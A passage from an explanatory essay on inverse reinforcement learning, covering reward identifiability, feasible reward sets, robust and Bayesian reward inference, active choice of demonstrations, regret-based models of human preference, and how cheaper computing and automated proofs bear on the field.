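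Skalse considers the agenda tractable because he got many results in a short time and few other people have tried. With a little more attention, he thinks, researchers could complete a mathematical theory of how to specify goals in one to three years. This is an optimistic estimate from someone who is trying to recruit other researchers, and some of his open problems are large:

- Nearly all his results assume a single agent who can see the whole state. A driver in traffic can't see what other drivers intend to do.
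- The STARC distances apply to one set of dynamics at a time. Skalse knew of no exact conditions under which two rewards rank all policies the same way under every possible dynamics, which would be a natural standard for transfer.
- Much of the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a real project would need.
- The theorems cover few realistic models of people. Skalse suggests studying prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses), people who plan only a few steps ahead, and preferences that change over time.

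A transport authority could use a finished theory to check whether its data and behavioural model were good enough to support a prediction. If they weren't, the authority would still have to find better data or a better model.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Most IRL algorithms pick one reward from the many that fit. A group at the Politecnico di Milano instead estimates the whole collection, which it calls the feasible set. If the expert always acts optimally, there is an exact formula for this set. Leaving out the time step, Metelli and colleagues give it as

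$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ can assign any number to each state. The penalty $A$ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be zero or more for the others. The two $V$ terms come from the shaping ambiguity. The penalty adds a second ambiguity, because watching a perfect expert doesn't show how bad the rejected actions are. Anyone who knows the dynamics and the expert's actions can write down the set without any planning.

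Restricting the form of the reward shrinks the set of possible rewards, but Metelli and colleagues showed that it can also make the answer sensitive to small errors. Suppose one road leads to car park P 51% of the time and otherwise to car park Q, while a second road leads to each half the time. If a driver cares only about where they park and takes the first road, they must like P at least as much as Q. But if a researcher mistakes the 51% for 49%, the same choice implies that the driver likes Q at least as much as P. Without the restriction, the driver might like the first road itself, so the small error hardly changes the set.

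With fixed recordings, researchers may not be able to determine the exact set of rewards that fit. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work that instead estimates a smaller set inside it and a larger one around it, and proves that these are the tightest such sets the data allow. A reward in the smaller set certainly fits, and a reward outside the larger one certainly doesn't.

A set of rewards is only useful if someone can act on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call partial identifiability the "primary obstacle" to using reward learning for anything beyond imitation and reward design. They recommend preparing for the worst reward in the set. If $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, they choose

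$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

The maximum is also a guarantee, since the loss can't be larger than this if the true reward is in the set.

In their example, Alice drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles on it and values each kind of object differently. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using one demonstration and five comparisons. The true answer is 0.39, but rewards in the feasible set give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence doesn't show which direction she prefers. The algorithm chooses the midpoint, 0.20, and reports that it could be wrong by up to 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64 and wouldn't report the possible error.

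This protection takes computation. The example used 1,200 iterations, each of which had to solve the MDP from the demonstration again under a new candidate reward. The number of iterations needed is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the algorithm covers only the task of judging how much someone prefers one policy to another. The guarantee also depends on the behavioural model, because the true reward may lie outside the set if the model is wrong. The margins of error that Kim and colleagues allow each demonstrator reduce this risk.

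### Using computation to measure uncertainty

Bayesian IRL gives each reward a probability instead of preparing for the worst one. The difficulty has been that accurate methods were slow and fast ones were overconfident. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Bajgar and colleagues try to get both speed and accuracy by learning a distribution over action values:

1. A neural network estimates the average value $Q$ of each action, how uncertain that value is, and how strongly the uncertainties go together. Demonstrations show which action in a state is better but not how good the state is, so all the values in a state could be too high or too low at once.
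2. A softmax turns these uncertain values into the probability of each demonstrated action.
3. Subtracting the value of what follows gives a distribution over rewards. That value is the maximum of several uncertain numbers, which has no simple formula, so the method approximates it by combining two actions at a time.
4. Training makes the demonstrated actions more probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

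None of these steps solves an MDP. Bajgar and colleagues also trained policies on the average inferred reward in the test on 100 random grids, where the method's uncertainty estimates were accurate. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, their method scored 71, a much slower sampling method scored 75, and the older fast method scored −22.

It is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from a game's screen. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. IQ-Learn does not estimate uncertainty.

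Knowing how uncertain the reward is hasn't yet made the policies much safer. Bajgar and colleagues trained a cautious policy to do well under the worst 10% of plausible rewards. On the grids, it averaged 49.7 in those cases, compared with 49.0 for the ordinary policy, a difference within the noise. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored about four points lower than the ordinary one.

The method reports ambiguity but can't remove it. If rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ predict the same behaviour, the demonstrations $D$ leave their relative probability unchanged:

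$$\frac{P(r_1\mid D)}{P(r_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}$$

At junction A, a researcher who starts out thinking the destination reward and the turning reward are equally likely will still think so after seeing the data. The researcher will then predict that either 27% or 73% of drivers will turn left after the roadworks, with equal probability. This is more useful than a confident wrong answer, but the equal probabilities come from the prior, not from the data.

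The reported uncertainty also doesn't include doubt about the behavioural model, in which the researcher has to specify how rational the expert is. In a test on small grids, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality did less harm than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, underestimating it worked better than using the true value. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring this value along with the reward.

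### Choosing the next demonstration

Researchers can use a method's estimate of its own uncertainty to request the demonstrations that would reduce it most. Bajgar and colleagues used their method to choose where the expert should start. On the grids, it learned almost as quickly as the slow sampling method, while the older fast method stopped improving after ten requests. In Lunar Lander, it did substantially better than choosing starting points at random. But new starting points don't change the dynamics, so they can't distinguish rewards that differ only by vouchers.

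Villin and colleagues (November 2026) choose the dynamics instead. Their method scores each environment $P$ by comparing the information it would add about each possible direction of error $v$ in the reward weights with the information collected so far:

$$g(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\,v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}\,v}$$

The matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ holds the information that one demonstration in $P$ would provide, and $\mathcal{H}_{\text{so far}}$ holds the total collected so far. Suppose past demonstrations contain 100 units of information about tolls and 2 about tunnels. An environment offering 50 units about tolls and 1 about tunnels scores 0.5. Another offering nothing about tolls and 4 units about tunnels scores 2, so the method picks the second environment. The experiments used a close variant of this rule.

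Choosing environments actively helps most when many of the available ones would repeat what the researcher already knows. Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations across ten random environments, then measured the worst loss in 1,000 new ones. When the ten were about equally different, taking them in turn gave a loss of 0.032, and choosing actively from the start gave 0.029. When some were near-duplicates and others unusual, taking them in turn gave 0.196, and choosing actively gave 0.126.

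Choosing an environment adds little computation because the method reuses policies it has already calculated to fit the reward. An earlier method for designing environments had to solve a number of MDPs proportional to the number of rounds so far times the number of environments available. With 100 mazes, that would be on the order of 5,000 MDPs in round 50. Fitting the reward still takes a lot of computation, so active IRL uses computing time to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, which suits a robotics laboratory. A wrong behavioural model still adds error in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour the model expects.

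### A better model can take more computation

A more accurate account of people sometimes makes the computing problem worse. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, researchers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would presumably prefer its driving.

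Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each clip by its regret, which here means how much value the decisions in the clip threw away. If $V^*$ is the best value achievable from a state, and the outcomes of actions are certain, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Suppose the penalty is 50 for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first car starts with a value of 0, incurs no penalty during the clip and ends with a value of −50, so its regret is 50. The second car could do no better than a scrape, so it starts at −5. It incurs the penalty of 5 during the clip and ends at 0, so its regret is 0. A softmax over the two regrets then gives the probability of preferring each clip.

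Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, whom they had taught to play a delivery game with known rewards. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the clip that people preferred, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. The total-reward model did this well only with the help of a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve it.

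Adding up the rewards in a clip takes no planning, but calculating its regret requires $V^*$, which brings back the inner planning loop. Knox and colleagues avoid most of this computation by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how much of each feature every policy would collect from every state. For any new reward weights, the value of each policy is then a weighted sum, and they use the highest of these values to approximate $V^*$. The approximation is poor if none of the prepared policies performs well under the new reward.

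At Google Maps, planning carefully for only ten turns took less computation and matched drivers' routes slightly better than the full maximum-entropy model.

The regret model describes people's comparisons better than the total-reward model does, but if it is right, comparisons reveal less about which reward will transfer than researchers had hoped. Knox and colleagues proved that, under the regret model, unlimited comparisons of every kind of clip would recover a reward with the right best policies, whereas under the total-reward model they can fail to do so in several common settings. But vouchers change the value of every action in a state equally, so they don't affect regret. At junction A, turning right has a regret of 1 under both the destination reward and the turning reward, so people who judge by regret can't show which of these rewards is correct. Judgements of total reward could,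 because turning left itself earns nothing under the destination reward and 1 under the turning reward.

### Asking as well as watching

Some researchers argue for collecting other kinds of evidence instead of extracting more from demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. Users give feedback on what an agent does, a reward model learns from that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model. Someone who can't fly a helicopter can still tell a good landing from a bad one, so the demonstrator's skill no longer limits what the agent can learn.

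Questions can also cover situations that have never occurred. Researchers can ask drivers whether they would use a free tunnel, even if every tunnel in the recordings charges a toll.

Lazzati and Metelli put this argument in terms of the feasible set. Each piece of evidence allows some rewards and excludes others, and the true reward must be among those that all the evidence allows:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_1 \cap \mathcal{R}_2 \cap \mathcal{R}_3 \cap \cdots$$

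One set of possible reward functions might come from demonstrations and another from comparisons. A correction can also define a set. If a passenger tells a car to take a different road, the new route must be at least as good in the passenger's view as the old one. An instruction such as "avoid tunnels even when they're free" limits the reward directly. Adding evidence can shrink the set of reward functions that fit all the evidence, but can never enlarge it.

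This kind of evidence can also reduce computing. The regret model and the total-reward model agree when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task, and have no randomness in their outcomes, so researchers can use whichever model needs less computing. Complete chatbot responses to the same prompt meet these conditions.

Each set is only as reliable as its own behavioural model. Skalse gives the example of people who say they prefer dark chocolate but usually choose milk chocolate when offered both. An algorithm that took both facts at face value would either find no reward that fits or settle on one that matches nobody's preferences. Another of his open problems is how to combine evidence safely when every source may be misleading. One simple approach is to choose a policy that does reasonably well under the reward from each source.

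Extra feedback may also be unavailable, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge, and some tasks are too complex for people to judge directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes reward modeling as a way to eventually handle such tasks, but leaves open whether researchers can overcome the difficulties.

### Cheaper AI and automated proofs

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using AI models, not of solving a Markov decision process (MDP). The decline helps most directly where a language model judges answers or writes the code for a faster algorithm.

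If planning did get 13 times cheaper each year, a $37,000 training run like the one at Google Maps would cost less than $3,000 a year later. The curse of dimensionality would take longer to overcome. For the robot arm with seven joints, halving the permitted error multiplied the worst-case work by about 34 billion. Falling prices would take more than nine years to offset that increase, and just as long to offset the next halving. Cheaper computing therefore helps a lot with large road networks, but much less with the hardest continuous problems unless researchers can exploit their structure.

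Automated proofs could speed up the theory too. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. Several open questions about IRL are precise enough to give to an AI, including the possible trade-off between data and computing time under random dynamics. To the extent that the missing science consists of theorems, computing power is becoming a way to produce it. Skalse's estimate of one to three years didn't allow for strong AI help with proofs.

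Proofs can't supply missing assumptions. A proof can show that a normalisation is enough to identify a reward, but it can't show that being at L is worth 1 to a particular driver. Nor can it show whether someone who takes the longer road is making a mistake or enjoying the view. Some theorems show that behaviour alone can't answer such questions, so a better theorem prover couldn't answer them from behaviour alone either.

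These assumptions have to come from measurements, experiments, people's own accounts or judgements about what counts as a mistake. AI can help collect that evidence. A language model might also use what people have written to suggest plausible assumptions, such as that drivers prefer green lights. For less obvious preferences, somebody would still have to check the suggestion with the people concerned.
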